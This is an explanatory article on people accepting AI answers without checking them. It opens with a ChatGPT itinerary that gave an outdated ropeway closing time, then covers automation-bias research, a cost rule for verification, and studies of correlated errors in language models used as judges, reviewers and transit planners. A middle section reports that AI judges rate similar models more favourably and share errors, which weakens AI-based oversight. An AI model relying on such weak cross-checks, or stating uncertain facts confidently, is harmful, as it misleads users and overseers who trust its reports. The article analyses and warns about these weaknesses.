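# Accepting AI output without checking it, and how to verify results against the real system

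## What it means to accept an AI result without checking it

Accepting an AI result without checking it means acting on what an AI system has produced, such as a chatbot's answer or a piece of code, before comparing it with the thing it describes. Psychologists wrote about the same habit in control rooms in the 1980s and in simulated cockpits in the 1990s, and much of their vocabulary is still useful.

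In 2025 Dana Yao and her husband Robert used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to plan a sunset hike on Mount Misen, a 535-metre mountain on the island of Miyajima near Hiroshima. ChatGPT's answer gave 17:30 as the time of the last ropeway down, but the ropeway had already closed when the couple reached the summit. "So, we were stuck at the mountain top," Yao told the BBC, whose travel section ran the story that September. ZME Science's *Why trusting AI to plan your vacation could be a total disaster* retells the BBC report. The story rests on Yao's own account, so AI Incident Database's *Incident 1635* (2026), an entry in a public register of harms involving AI, uses the word "reportedly". The entry gives no exact date for the hike. Walking down after sunset is risky. In a safety leaflet, Hiroshima Prefecture warns of slippery rock and disorienting forest, says the official trails take an hour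 and a half to two hours on foot, and asks walkers to be down by sunset because the trails have no lights.

ChatGPT gave the couple a time that was an hour too late, and they decided to climb based on it. They could have checked the operator's website first, but it seems that nobody did. The error and the decision to rely on it are separate events with separate remedies. A better model would make fewer errors, but it would not help a traveller who encounters one of those that remain.

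In *AI didn't ruin your trip, you did*, the blogger fialka puts the whole blame on the human decision, not the technology, because anyone could have confirmed the closing time on the official site or at the station. She is right that this check was easy, but it is less clear that the couple should have known to make it. An itinerary contains dozens of such details, and a traveller who looked up every one would have saved little time by asking a chatbot. The effort a check takes matters as much as whether the check is possible. Even if the blame is fair, it doesn't explain why people skip easy checks.

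### The timetable and the ropeway

*Verification*, or a check, means comparing an AI result with the real system or an authoritative source before acting on it. The *real system* is the thing the result is about, and its actual state determines whether the result is true. Here, that means whether the cabins are moving on the cable. An *authoritative source* is the record kept by whoever runs or decides the matter, which here is the operator's timetable.

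On most days the timetable matches the actual service. Miyajima Ropeway's *Hours, Fares & Facilities* lists the final return at 16:30 and includes a warning that the ropeway stops in strong winds and thunderstorms and for maintenance twice a year. The timetable therefore still shows a 16:30 descent on an afternoon when wind has stopped the ropeway. To deal with this, the operator also posts a dated line on the day's operation above the regular hours on its home page, *Where sky and sea become ONE*. Early on 29 July 2026 it read "Normal service". That line can also go out of date within the day. *The Ultimate Guide to Mt. Misen and Miyajima Ropeway*, on the travel blog Visit Japan Vegetarian, describes a visit on which staff told the writers at the ferry that wind had stopped the ropeway, and they then happened to be near the station when it started again.

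The timetable is a good check on a plan made a week ahead, but a less reliable one at four in the afternoon on the mountain. Checking the timetable would have been enough for the couple. A Japanese visitor leaflet on miyajima.or.jp, in a copy saved in April 2025, already listed 16:30 as the last descent and referred readers to the ropeway's site for current service status.

Some official-looking pages would have repeated ChatGPT's error. *A point-by-point guide for climbing Mount Misen from sea level*, by the Ministry of the Environment, Hiroshima Prefecture and Hatsukaichi City, is still online and lists the last descent from March to October as 17:30, the time ChatGPT gave. A note below the table dates the hours to 31 March 2013. Directo Japón's undated leaflet *Access to Miyajima* also lists 17:30, alongside a one-way fare of 1,000 yen, which is now 1,100. ChatGPT's time was once right,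 so a traveller who compared it with the 2013 guide would have been reassured to find three public bodies apparently confirming it. A check therefore needs to be *independent*, meaning unlikely to repeat the error it is supposed to catch.

### Counting the two ways to go wrong

A person deciding whether to accept an output can make two kinds of error. *Over-reliance* is accepting a wrong output, measured as the share of wrong outputs that people accept. *Under-reliance* is rejecting a correct output, measured as the share of correct outputs that people reject. Forgetting that these two rates have different denominators causes a good deal of confusion.

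Suppose a chatbot gives 100 departure times, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong (the numbers are invented). A user who accepts them all has an over-reliance of 100%, because they accepted all 10 wrong times. A user who rejects them all has an over-reliance of zero but an under-reliance of 100%, because they rejected all 90 right times. A third user accepts 81 of the right times and 3 of the wrong ones, for an under-reliance of 10% and an over-reliance of 30%. Which user does best depends on how bad a missed train is compared with spending a minute looking up a time. Yao's case counts only towards over-reliance, and a single case can't give a rate.

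### Why a wrong time comes out fluent

ChatGPT is built on a language model, a program that has been through a very large body of text and produces new text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every candidate token given the text so far,

$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}),$$

selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Nothing in that expression refers to a ropeway. After a phrase such as "the last ropeway down leaves at", half past five is a perfectly ordinary continuation, and the sentence that contains it is as grammatical and as calm as the sentence with 16:30 would have been. AFAR's *If You're Using AI to Plan Your Travel*, an article in a travel magazine, describes chatbots as choosing words only by which is likeliest to come next. That leaves out the later stages of training and the search tools that current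 assistants have, but it gets the central point across: fluency comes from the same procedure whether the content is true or false. Rayid Ghani, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, made much the same remark to the BBC, in the interview that ZME Science quotes.

A model can also give a wrong answer because some of its training text is out of date. That text stops at some date and includes much older pages, so a timetable that has changed once will appear in both versions, perhaps with the old one on more pages. The 2013 guide shows how ChatGPT could have answered 17:30 without inventing it, though nothing shows that the guide was its source. People usually call false output *hallucination*, but the word properly means content that a model states as fact and that has no basis in its sources or in the world. An outdated closing time has a basis, but it misleads a person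 on the summit as much as an invented one would.

Many assistants can now look things up, and a model that works through a task in several steps with tools such as web search is called an *agent*. Looking things up prevents some errors but introduces others. The search may not run, or it may return the old guide. Even if it returns the operator's page, the model still has to pick the right time, and the page lists 16:00 (the end of regular hours) next to 16:30 (the final return). The 2013 table is even easier to misread because it gives last descents at 17:00, 17:30 or 18:00, depending on the season. In each of these failures, the user still gets a clearly worded answer with a time in it.

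### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

Long before people had to check AI output, engineers assigned people to watch machines that were mostly right. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial process control, explains why this works badly. The designer automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge gives two reasons why the operator can't.

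One reason is attention. Experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, she remarks, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The other reason is knowledge. If the computer processes more factors, and faster, than a person can, the person can't follow its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But the computer is often there because human judgement was not good enough, so it is unclear on what grounds the operator can accept or refuse the results. The couple on Mount Misen had the same problem. They asked because they didn't know the hours, so they could check 17:30 only against a general sense of when ropeways close.

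Bainbridge also noticed that a control system can hide a failure by continually correcting for it, so the readings stay normal and the trend shows only when it is beyond control. She recommended that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A later assessment, *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years*, credits her short paper with a profound influence on thinking about automation.

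In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term *automation bias* for people's tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary information from elsewhere. They identified two kinds of error that result from it. People make an *error of omission* when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. They make an *error of commission* when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without verifying it, or despite other evidence against it.

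*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment that measured how often people miss events an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever something needed a response. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended an action. The experimenters told this half that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments on the same screen contradicted. Students followed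 an average of 3.92 of these instructions, about two thirds, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

*Safety in Avionics* (2000), an article in the trade magazine Aviation Today, treated the published version of this work as a warning about cockpit design. That is a fair reading of the twelve trap events, but it leaves out the overall result. Across all 100 events, students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The aid improved performance overall but led to a new kind of mistake when it failed, and people who cite the experiment tend to mention only one of these findings. The participants were also undergraduates earning course credit, and no real aircraft were at risk.

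On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, which doesn't fit very well with the idea that they trusted it too much. Those who made more errors did tend to agree, in a questionnaire afterwards, that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges, but that sounds more like a division of labour than credulity. Alberdi (2009) objects to the term "over-reliance" on such grounds, because it suggests a single cause, and so invites remedies such as training or new procedures, when several different mechanisms can produce the same mistake. This is a good reason to define over-reliance purely as the number of wrong outputs accepted and leave the cause open.

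### What changes with language models

Errors of commission carry over to chatbots almost unchanged, as when the couple followed the chatbot's answer of 17:30. Errors of omission carry over too, in a form that is easier to overlook. For example, the ropeway requires an advance reservation on certain busy days. If a chatbot's plan leaves this out, the traveller has no wrong statement to catch.

The aid in Skitka's simulator covered only three types of event, and an accurate instrument for each was a few centimetres away, whereas a chatbot's output is open-ended. One itinerary can mix opening hours, distances, prices and place names. Each has a different authoritative source, and some have none that is easy to find. ZME Science mentions a family who followed an AI suggestion to Laurel Falls in the Smoky Mountains. Confirming that the waterfall exists would not have shown them that its trail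 had been closed for 18 months, which they later found out on Facebook.

A chatbot's wording is a poor guide to which details need checking. A person who is guessing at a closing time usually hesitates or says "I think". A chatbot may add a general caution, but it can state a wrong time as confidently as a right one. There is also no visible failure to alert the user. A crash at least stops a program, whereas a language model that produces a false time has still run normally.

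Checking is less tiring for a chatbot user than for Bainbridge's operator, who had to watch a dial for half an hour. A traveller who asks one question has only one answer to check. Fatigue therefore explains less of the failure to check than it did in the control room, and the lack of anything nearby to compare the answer with probably explains more.

### Trusting machines too little

People also make the opposite error of relying on algorithms too little (under-reliance). *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied forecasters who had to choose between a statistical algorithm and a human. After watching the algorithm perform, people became more reluctant to use it, even when they had seen it beat the human, because they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake. As a result, they turned down forecasts that were better on average.

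This finding is often summarised as "people distrust algorithms", which is broader than the evidence. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement, and they point out that the earlier paper concerns what happens after people see an algorithm err. The two results are compatible if seeing the error is what turns people away. People often don't see a chatbot's errors. For example, someone who changes plans because of a wrong closing time, and never goes up the mountain, may never learn that the time was wrong. Yao did see the error, and if she reacted as the forecasters did, she may now doubt a chatbot's next timetable even when it is correct.

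## When a check is worth its cost, and what makes it a real check

A traveler can't check every detail in a chatbot's itinerary, but can use simple arithmetic to decide which ones to leave unchecked. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is wrong, $d$ the chance that a check catches the error when there is one, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and $c$ the cost of the check, counting time as money.

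Someone who acts without checking expects to lose $pL$. Someone who checks pays $c$ every time, and still loses $L$ when the answer is wrong and the check misses it, for an expected total of $c + p(1-d)L$. Checking is the cheaper policy when $c + p(1-d)L < pL$, which simplifies to

$$p \times d \times L > c.$$

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot for the time of the last departure of the day. In this invented example, the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, the operator's page exposes 95% of those errors, and a missed departure costs $300 for a taxi and a hotel room. Checking the page saves an average of 0.05 × 0.95 × $300, or $14.25, so it is well worth doing if it takes a dollar's worth of time. If the chatbot instead recommends a café, with the same error rate and quality of check, a mistake means a wasted walk worth $5. Checking then saves only about 24 cents on average, less than the value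 of the time it takes, so the traveller is better off walking there without checking.

Nobody knows $p$ for a particular question, but a check is worth making whenever $p$ is above the break-even error rate, $c/(dL)$. That rate is 21% for the café and 0.35% for the last departure, so checking the departure time is worthwhile unless the chatbot gets fewer than one such time in 285 wrong. A rough guess at $p$ is enough to settle both cases.

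The rule applies only when the check comes before the commitment, because a later check can't avoid the whole loss. Checking the operator's page on the summit of Mount Misen at five in the afternoon could only have confirmed that the ropeway had closed. The rule is also based on averages, so someone who can't afford to lose $300, or who risks having to descend in the dark, has reason to check even when the error rate is well below the break-even point.

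The rule can also conflict with the measure of over-reliance, which counts against a traveller who sensibly skips the café check and finds the door locked. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to grading people by outcomes for this reason. They imagine a person who has been right 60% of the time, advised by an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is the correct policy even in the rare case when it is wrong. Their objection is sound as a point about blame. Their alternative is to judge whether the person relied on whichever party was expected to do better, but a chatbot user rarely knows the expected accuracy, whereas an experimenter can count accepted errors.

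### Do people weigh the cost?

The rule describes what a person should do, and *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people already do something like this. They weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right, the paper argues, and accept the AI's answer when the effort looks too great. Online participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, which ran through a wall when the AI was wrong.

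In small mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the drawn route made no difference to over-reliance, presumably because solving the maze was about as easy as inspecting the route. In mazes of 50 by 50, it reduced over-reliance. The team had also expected a reduction at 25 by 25 but didn't find one. Over-reliance was higher when they wrote the same route in words ("left, up, right") than when they drew it. In a small follow-up, the line turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong exits. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

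Participants checked more when checking was easier and when the stakes were higher, as the rule predicts. But the mazes were a favourable setting. Participants had practised with feedback and had seen the AI fail, so they had some idea of $p$. Everything they needed to catch an error was also on the screen, whereas a chatbot user has to think of opening another page.

Fok and Weld use the maze result in a broader argument about explanations, which designers often add to AI advice in the hope that people will spot the bad advice. They hold that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In one of their examples, an AI calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The highlights are accurate, but the review ends by calling the film terrible, so a reader who trusts them will wrongly accept the AI's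 answer. In the other, an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, which is enough for the reader to verify the answer.

Their table of earlier experiments lists 29 pairings of a task with a type of explanation. In five of them the explanation allowed verification, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain, and in the remaining three the gain also appeared without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were published, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of judgement. By their standard, a chatbot that links to the ropeway's page and quotes the line on the final return reduces $c$ to one click. A paragraph on how ropeways usually set their seasonal hours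 would not reduce $c$, but it might still reassure the reader.

### What agreement is worth

The term $d$ is easy to overestimate. The 2013 guide to Mount Misen takes no more effort to open than the operator's page, but it gives the same wrong time as ChatGPT, 17:30, so its $d$ for that error is zero. The value of $d$ depends on how often the second source repeats the first one's mistake, and Bayes' rule turns that frequency into a probability.

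Every number in this example is an assumption. A chatbot's first answer is wrong 10% of the time. When the answer is right, a second source confirms it 95% of the time. When it is wrong, the second source repeats the same error with probability $r$. The chance that the answer is wrong even though the two sources agree is

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.10\,r}{0.10\,r + 0.90 \times 0.95}.$$

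Suppose the second source is another language model that repeats the error in 60% of cases, so $r = 0.6$. The fraction is then 0.06/0.915, and agreement lowers the chance of error from 10% to 6.6%. If the second source is instead the operator's own page and repeats the error in 1% of cases, the fraction is 0.001/0.856, or about 0.12%. Both checks confirm right answers equally often, so the difference comes entirely from $r$.

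If the second model disagrees, though, the chance that the first was wrong rises from 10% to 47%, because in every 100 answers the second model disagrees with 4 wrong ones and 4.5 right ones. So a second model is passable for flagging possible errors but poor for confirming that an answer is right, which is what most people want when they ask a second chatbot. Swedish State Railways used disagreement as a warning in the Gothenburg area, where two separately written programs controlled the signals and any difference between their results turned the lights red.

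A weak check can still pass the cost rule. With $r = 0.6$, the second model catches 40% of errors, so on the $300 departure it is worth 0.05 × 0.40 × 300, or $6, for perhaps a dollar's effort. But checking the operator's page takes the same effort and is worth $14.25, and a traveller who has just heard two chatbots agree is less likely to do it.

### How often language models share their errors

The 60% was an assumption, but several teams have tried to measure how often models fail together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models using their existing answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among questions that both models got wrong, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared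 with 33% if the models had picked randomly among the wrong options. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

That 60% leaves out every question that the second model answered correctly, so it must be higher than the figure in the Bayes example, which is the chance that a second model repeats a given error. The study does show that models choose the same wrong answers far more often than chance would predict. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

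Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion about capable models with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree often just because both are usually right, so the team subtracted the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}.$$

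A value of zero means the models agree no more than their accuracy explains. Their version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities each model gives to the options. They then had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Markers gave higher scores to models that resembled them (the correlation averaged 0.84), and a weaker link remained after the team controlled for accuracy. A marker tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. In one case a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% against 41%.

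Those models are old by now. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, as judges of which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs with known answers, each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges each err with probability $e$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance that one errs given that the other has is $e + \rho(1-e)$. With $e = 0.08$ and $\rho = 0.56$, this is about 60%. Because there are only two options, two judges who are both wrong have made the same mistake, so this result matches the assumed figure, though it comes from judging responses rather than reading timetables.

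Voting among the three hardly helped. The majority was right on 93.3% of the pairs, while the judges averaged 92% individually. By the team's formula for effective sample size, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, three such judges provide as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one (a model whose parameters anyone can download) reduced the error correlation to 0.07. But a second judge has to be competent as well as independent. The five small models were right only about two thirds of the time, and a mixed panel of eleven judges scored 91.5%, below the three leading models on their own.

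Part of the correlation could come from faulty answer keys, because when the key is wrong on an item, good judges will all be marked wrong on it. Hossain and colleagues corrupted up to 10% of the labels, and the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they tested this on ten open-weight judges that disagree with the key on more than a third of items, so a few bad labels make little difference. For a judge that disagrees with the key on 8% of items, bad labels could account for a large share of the apparent errors, so the 0.56 figure for the leading models may be too high.

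On other tasks, how much models' errors overlap varies widely. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites as typical among people. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) put 3,000 factual questions about writing systems to four models. On 172 of them, all four agreed on a wrong answer, so polling them would have made someone more confident in that answer.

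Different models' errors seem to overlap less in translation. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined 150 Pali passages in which at least one model made a major error, and in 132 of them it found the error in only one model's version. But the judges reviewed only translations that an automatic score had flagged, and more than half of the versions of those 150 passages went unjudged, so the true overlap could be larger. Models' errors may differ more from one another when they write freely than when they pick from four options.

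Asking the same model again is the weakest kind of second opinion. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models estimated quantities, errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. Thirty answers from one model were equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers. A model that rereads its own answer starts with the same problem.

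Using a different model as a reviewer helps a bit in finding errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that a single model had written. Two reviews by that same model in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the paper is a single-author preprint and its records of the same-model reviews lack the raw output. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors. A lawyer who had AI review his AI-assisted brief relied on this kind of check.

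The models in these studies answer from what they have learned, which is probably the main reason their errors overlap. For a second opinion, using a different source matters more than using a different company's chatbot. If two rival companies' chatbots both learned from the 2013 guide, they still share one source. Either chatbot would add a second source by opening the operator's page.

### Twenty-seven programs and one specification

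Software engineers faced this problem forty years ago with programs written by people. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions at once and takes the majority result. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together on one in a million. Engineers had already used paired programs in the flap controls of the Airbus A310.

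Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 test cases. They then ran it on a million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

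Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Jack Ganssle, who edits *The Embedded Muse*, quotes the experimenters' conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". The students hadn't copied from each other, but some parts of the problem were harder than others, and when the experimenters asked which parts had given trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Keeping programmers apart prevents them from passing errors on to each other, but they can still make mistakes on the same hard parts.

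Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment using the original specification, with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures traced back to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification, and they occurred across languages and agents.

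Redundancy still helped. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, and a majority vote of three failed on an average of 131. Most of the possible trios, 11,844 out of 17,296, had no failures at all. Ron and colleagues are right to stress this large practical gain, but it is far smaller than independence would have produced. At the same average failure rate, a majority vote of three independent programs would fail less than once in a million inputs. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated an average trio's failures by a factor of several hundred.

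### If the models get better

Waiting for better models is a reasonable answer up to a point, because as models improve, $p$ falls and so does the value of every check. At an error rate of 0.5%, checking the last departure is still worth $1.43 for a dollar's effort. At 0.1% it is worth 29 cents, so a traveller who checks is wasting time. Similarly, if an adviser is right 99.999% of the time, as in Fok and Weld's example, a person who is right 60% of the time will nearly always make things worse by overruling it.

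But the $p$ in the rule is specific to the question being asked, and it can differ greatly from the model's average. A chatbot that is right on 99.9% of all questions may do much worse on closing times that changed last month, and training it on older pages won't fix those errors. A user who hears that the model has improved therefore learns little about whether a particular answer is right.

People may also get worse at catching errors as errors become rarer. Psychologists have found this in visual search, where people looking for a target, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They call this the *low-prevalence effect*. It resembles the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described in control rooms, but it depends on how rare the target is and doesn't require hours of watching. The experiments use images, so applying the result to AI text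 is an inference. That inference seems most plausible for checks that involve reading a long output for anything that looks wrong, and less plausible for comparing one departure time with one line of a timetable, which takes little searching.

The low-prevalence effect also does not show that better models are more dangerous. Suppose $p$ falls from 5% to 0.5% and, because errors are now rare, $d$ falls from 95% to 70% (these numbers are also invented). The reader now misses 30% of errors instead of 5%, but the share of all answers that are wrong and missed still falls from 0.25% to 0.15%. Because $d$ is a factor in the rule, its fall also makes reading through the output less worthwhile. With these numbers, reading is worth about $1.05 for the departure. The effect is therefore a good reason to replace reading with a direct comparison rather than do more of it.

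A stronger objection is that the stakes may rise as errors become rarer. If the error rate $p$ falls to a tenth and people respond by handing over decisions with ten times the potential loss $L$, $p \times L$ doesn't change, and neither does the case for checking. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay that lists three AI tools as co-authors, Stein argues that AI makes it easier to attempt complex tasks and that people who use reliable systems learn to stop checking them, a habit he calls "learned carelessness". He offers no measurements of either effect. Whether $L$ rises as fast as $p$ falls is an open question, and the answer will differ between travel and medicine.

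Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that more capable models make more similar errors, and the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested shared more of their errors than the small ones did. So as $p$ falls, a second model, though the easiest check to use, may also become less likely to catch the errors that remain, whereas the operator's page doesn't become less reliable as a check when models improve.

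The loss of skill is the hardest objection to fit into the rule, which treats $c$ and $d$ as fixed. Stein imagines a hiring manager who lets an AI rank the applications, reads fewer of them each month and gradually loses the sense of what a strong candidate looks like. Each check may have been worth skipping on its own, but together the skipped checks make the manager slower and less reliable at the next one, until checking is no longer worth the effort. Calculating one decision at a time leaves out this loss of skill. The size of the loss depends on the task. Anyone can still read a timetable after ten years without reading one, but judging a contract or a statistical analysis takes practice.

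People may not notice when their checking has become weak. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 scientists' accounts of how they had judged a piece of AI-written code. Over half said they had run it, which exposes a crash but not a plausible wrong number. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. The scientists' confidence in their evaluation had no reliable connection with the checks they reported, but was associated with how much they trusted the tool and how well they thought they could have done the task themselves. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether anyone's skill had declined, but it suggests that feeling sure of a check is little evidence that the check was good.

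## AI answers about public transport compared with the operator's data

Many transit operators publish their stops, lines and times as data files, so anyone can check each part of an AI answer about a journey. In the tests so far, language models working from memory got most routes wrong. Models with access to a routing service did much better, but they could still misreport its results.

### What there is to compare

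The usual format for this data is *GTFS*, the General Transit Feed Specification, a set of plain text tables. One operator's set of tables is a *feed*. A companion format, GTFS Realtime, provides delays, cancellations and vehicle positions as they happen. A *routing engine*, such as the one used by Google Maps, is a program that searches timetables for routes between two places.

The table lists the parts of an answer about a journey and where to compare each one.

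| Part of the answer | Where to compare it | A typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | `stops.txt` (names and coordinates) | A stop of the same name in another district |
| Line | `routes.txt` and `trips.txt` | A real line that doesn't serve the stop |
| Departure time | `stop_times.txt` with `calendar.txt` | A weekday time given for a Sunday |
| Transfer | `stop_times.txt` for both trips, `transfers.txt` | The second vehicle leaves before the first arrives |
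| Walk to the stop | A street map or a routing engine | A long walk left out |
| Service today | GTFS Realtime or the operator's status page | A cancelled trip |

Suppose a chatbot says the last number 12 bus on Sunday leaves Market Square at 23:40. A person could check this in the operator's timetable data, if it is published in the GTFS format. They would find the stop's identifier in `stops.txt` and the line's in `routes.txt`, list the line's trips in `trips.txt`, keep those that run on Sundays according to `calendar.txt`, and look up their times at that stop in `stop_times.txt`. Holidays can override the weekly pattern, and operators list those exceptions in `calendar_dates.txt`. GTFS also lets operators count times after midnight as part of the previous day's service, so a bus at 00:20 on Monday can appear under Sunday as 24:20:00. The 23:40 bus could therefore exist but not be the last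 one.

Few travellers would search the operator's data by hand to check a chatbot's answer, but the operator's journey planner does the same lookup in seconds. If the chatbot took its answer from that planner, checking there will show whether the chatbot misread it, but not whether the planner's own data is wrong.

### Six models in four Chinese cities

In *TransitLM*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested six general-purpose models on 1,000 journeys in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Chengdu. The whole team works for Amap, Alibaba's navigation platform, which supplied the data. Each query gave the city, the coordinates of the origin and destination, and a question in ordinary language. The model had to name the lines and the stations where the traveller would get on and off.

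A route counted as *connected* if a shared line or a recorded transfer linked each station to the next. It counted as an *exact match* if its lines and stations were the same as those of a reference route. Without any tools, the models produced connected routes for 45.0% to 75.5% of queries, and their exact-match rates ranged from 15.4% to 40.2%. But Guo and colleagues calculated the exact-match rate among connected routes only, so the share of all queries with a matching route is lower:

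$$\text{match rate (all queries)} = \text{connected rate} \times \text{match rate (connected routes)}.$$

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the six, this is 0.755 × 0.402, or about 30%. The table shows the same calculation for all six models, first alone and then with access to Amap's routing interface.

| Model | Connected, alone | Match, alone | Connected, with Amap | Match, with Amap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
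| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.5% | 30.4% | 98.3% | 72.1% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 61.6% | 20.7% | 97.8% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.9% | 15.4% | 98.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 60.5% | 11.1% | 97.3% | 69.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 45.0% | 8.9% | 96.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 7.4% | 96.5% | 69.6% |

A connected route can still be useless to the traveller. When Guo and colleagues removed the place names and left only coordinates, connectivity rose for all six models, including from 64.9% to 80.3% for DeepSeek. But the share of DeepSeek's connected routes that began and ended within reach of the traveller fell from 72.0% to 16.8%. The model had apparently used well-known stations that it could link correctly but that were in the wrong part of the city. Checking that the line runs between the two stations would not have caught this error.

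The models also estimated distance, duration and fare poorly. Even when the route matched exactly, their figures were acceptable only 20% to 47% of the time, depending on the model. A figure counted as acceptable if it was off by no more than 10%, or by no more than 500 metres, five minutes or one yuan. The test didn't cover departure times, so it doesn't measure how often a model gets the last train right.

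Amap's interface gave the models a list of candidate routes to choose from. The exact-match rate among connected routes then rose to between 71.7% and 74.4%, and the large gap between the best and worst models nearly disappeared, because the weaker models had mainly lacked data.

### When a mismatch is not an error

With a routing engine at hand, the models matched the reference route about 73% of the time, but the other routes probably weren't all wrong. The reference was the route a real traveller had chosen and followed, and the benchmark included only cases where Amap also ranked that route first. Two stations in Beijing may be linked by a direct bus, a quicker subway ride with one change, and a slower subway ride with a shorter walk. If a model suggests the bus and the traveller took the subway, the benchmark counts that different choice as a mismatch.

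The reference route was always Amap's first choice, so a program that copied the top candidate would have matched it every time if the interface still returned the same list. Six models of very different ability levelled off at nearly the same match rate, which suggests that the list had changed or that the models chose another candidate. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of their routes were disconnected, which is better evidence of garbling than a mismatch with the reference.

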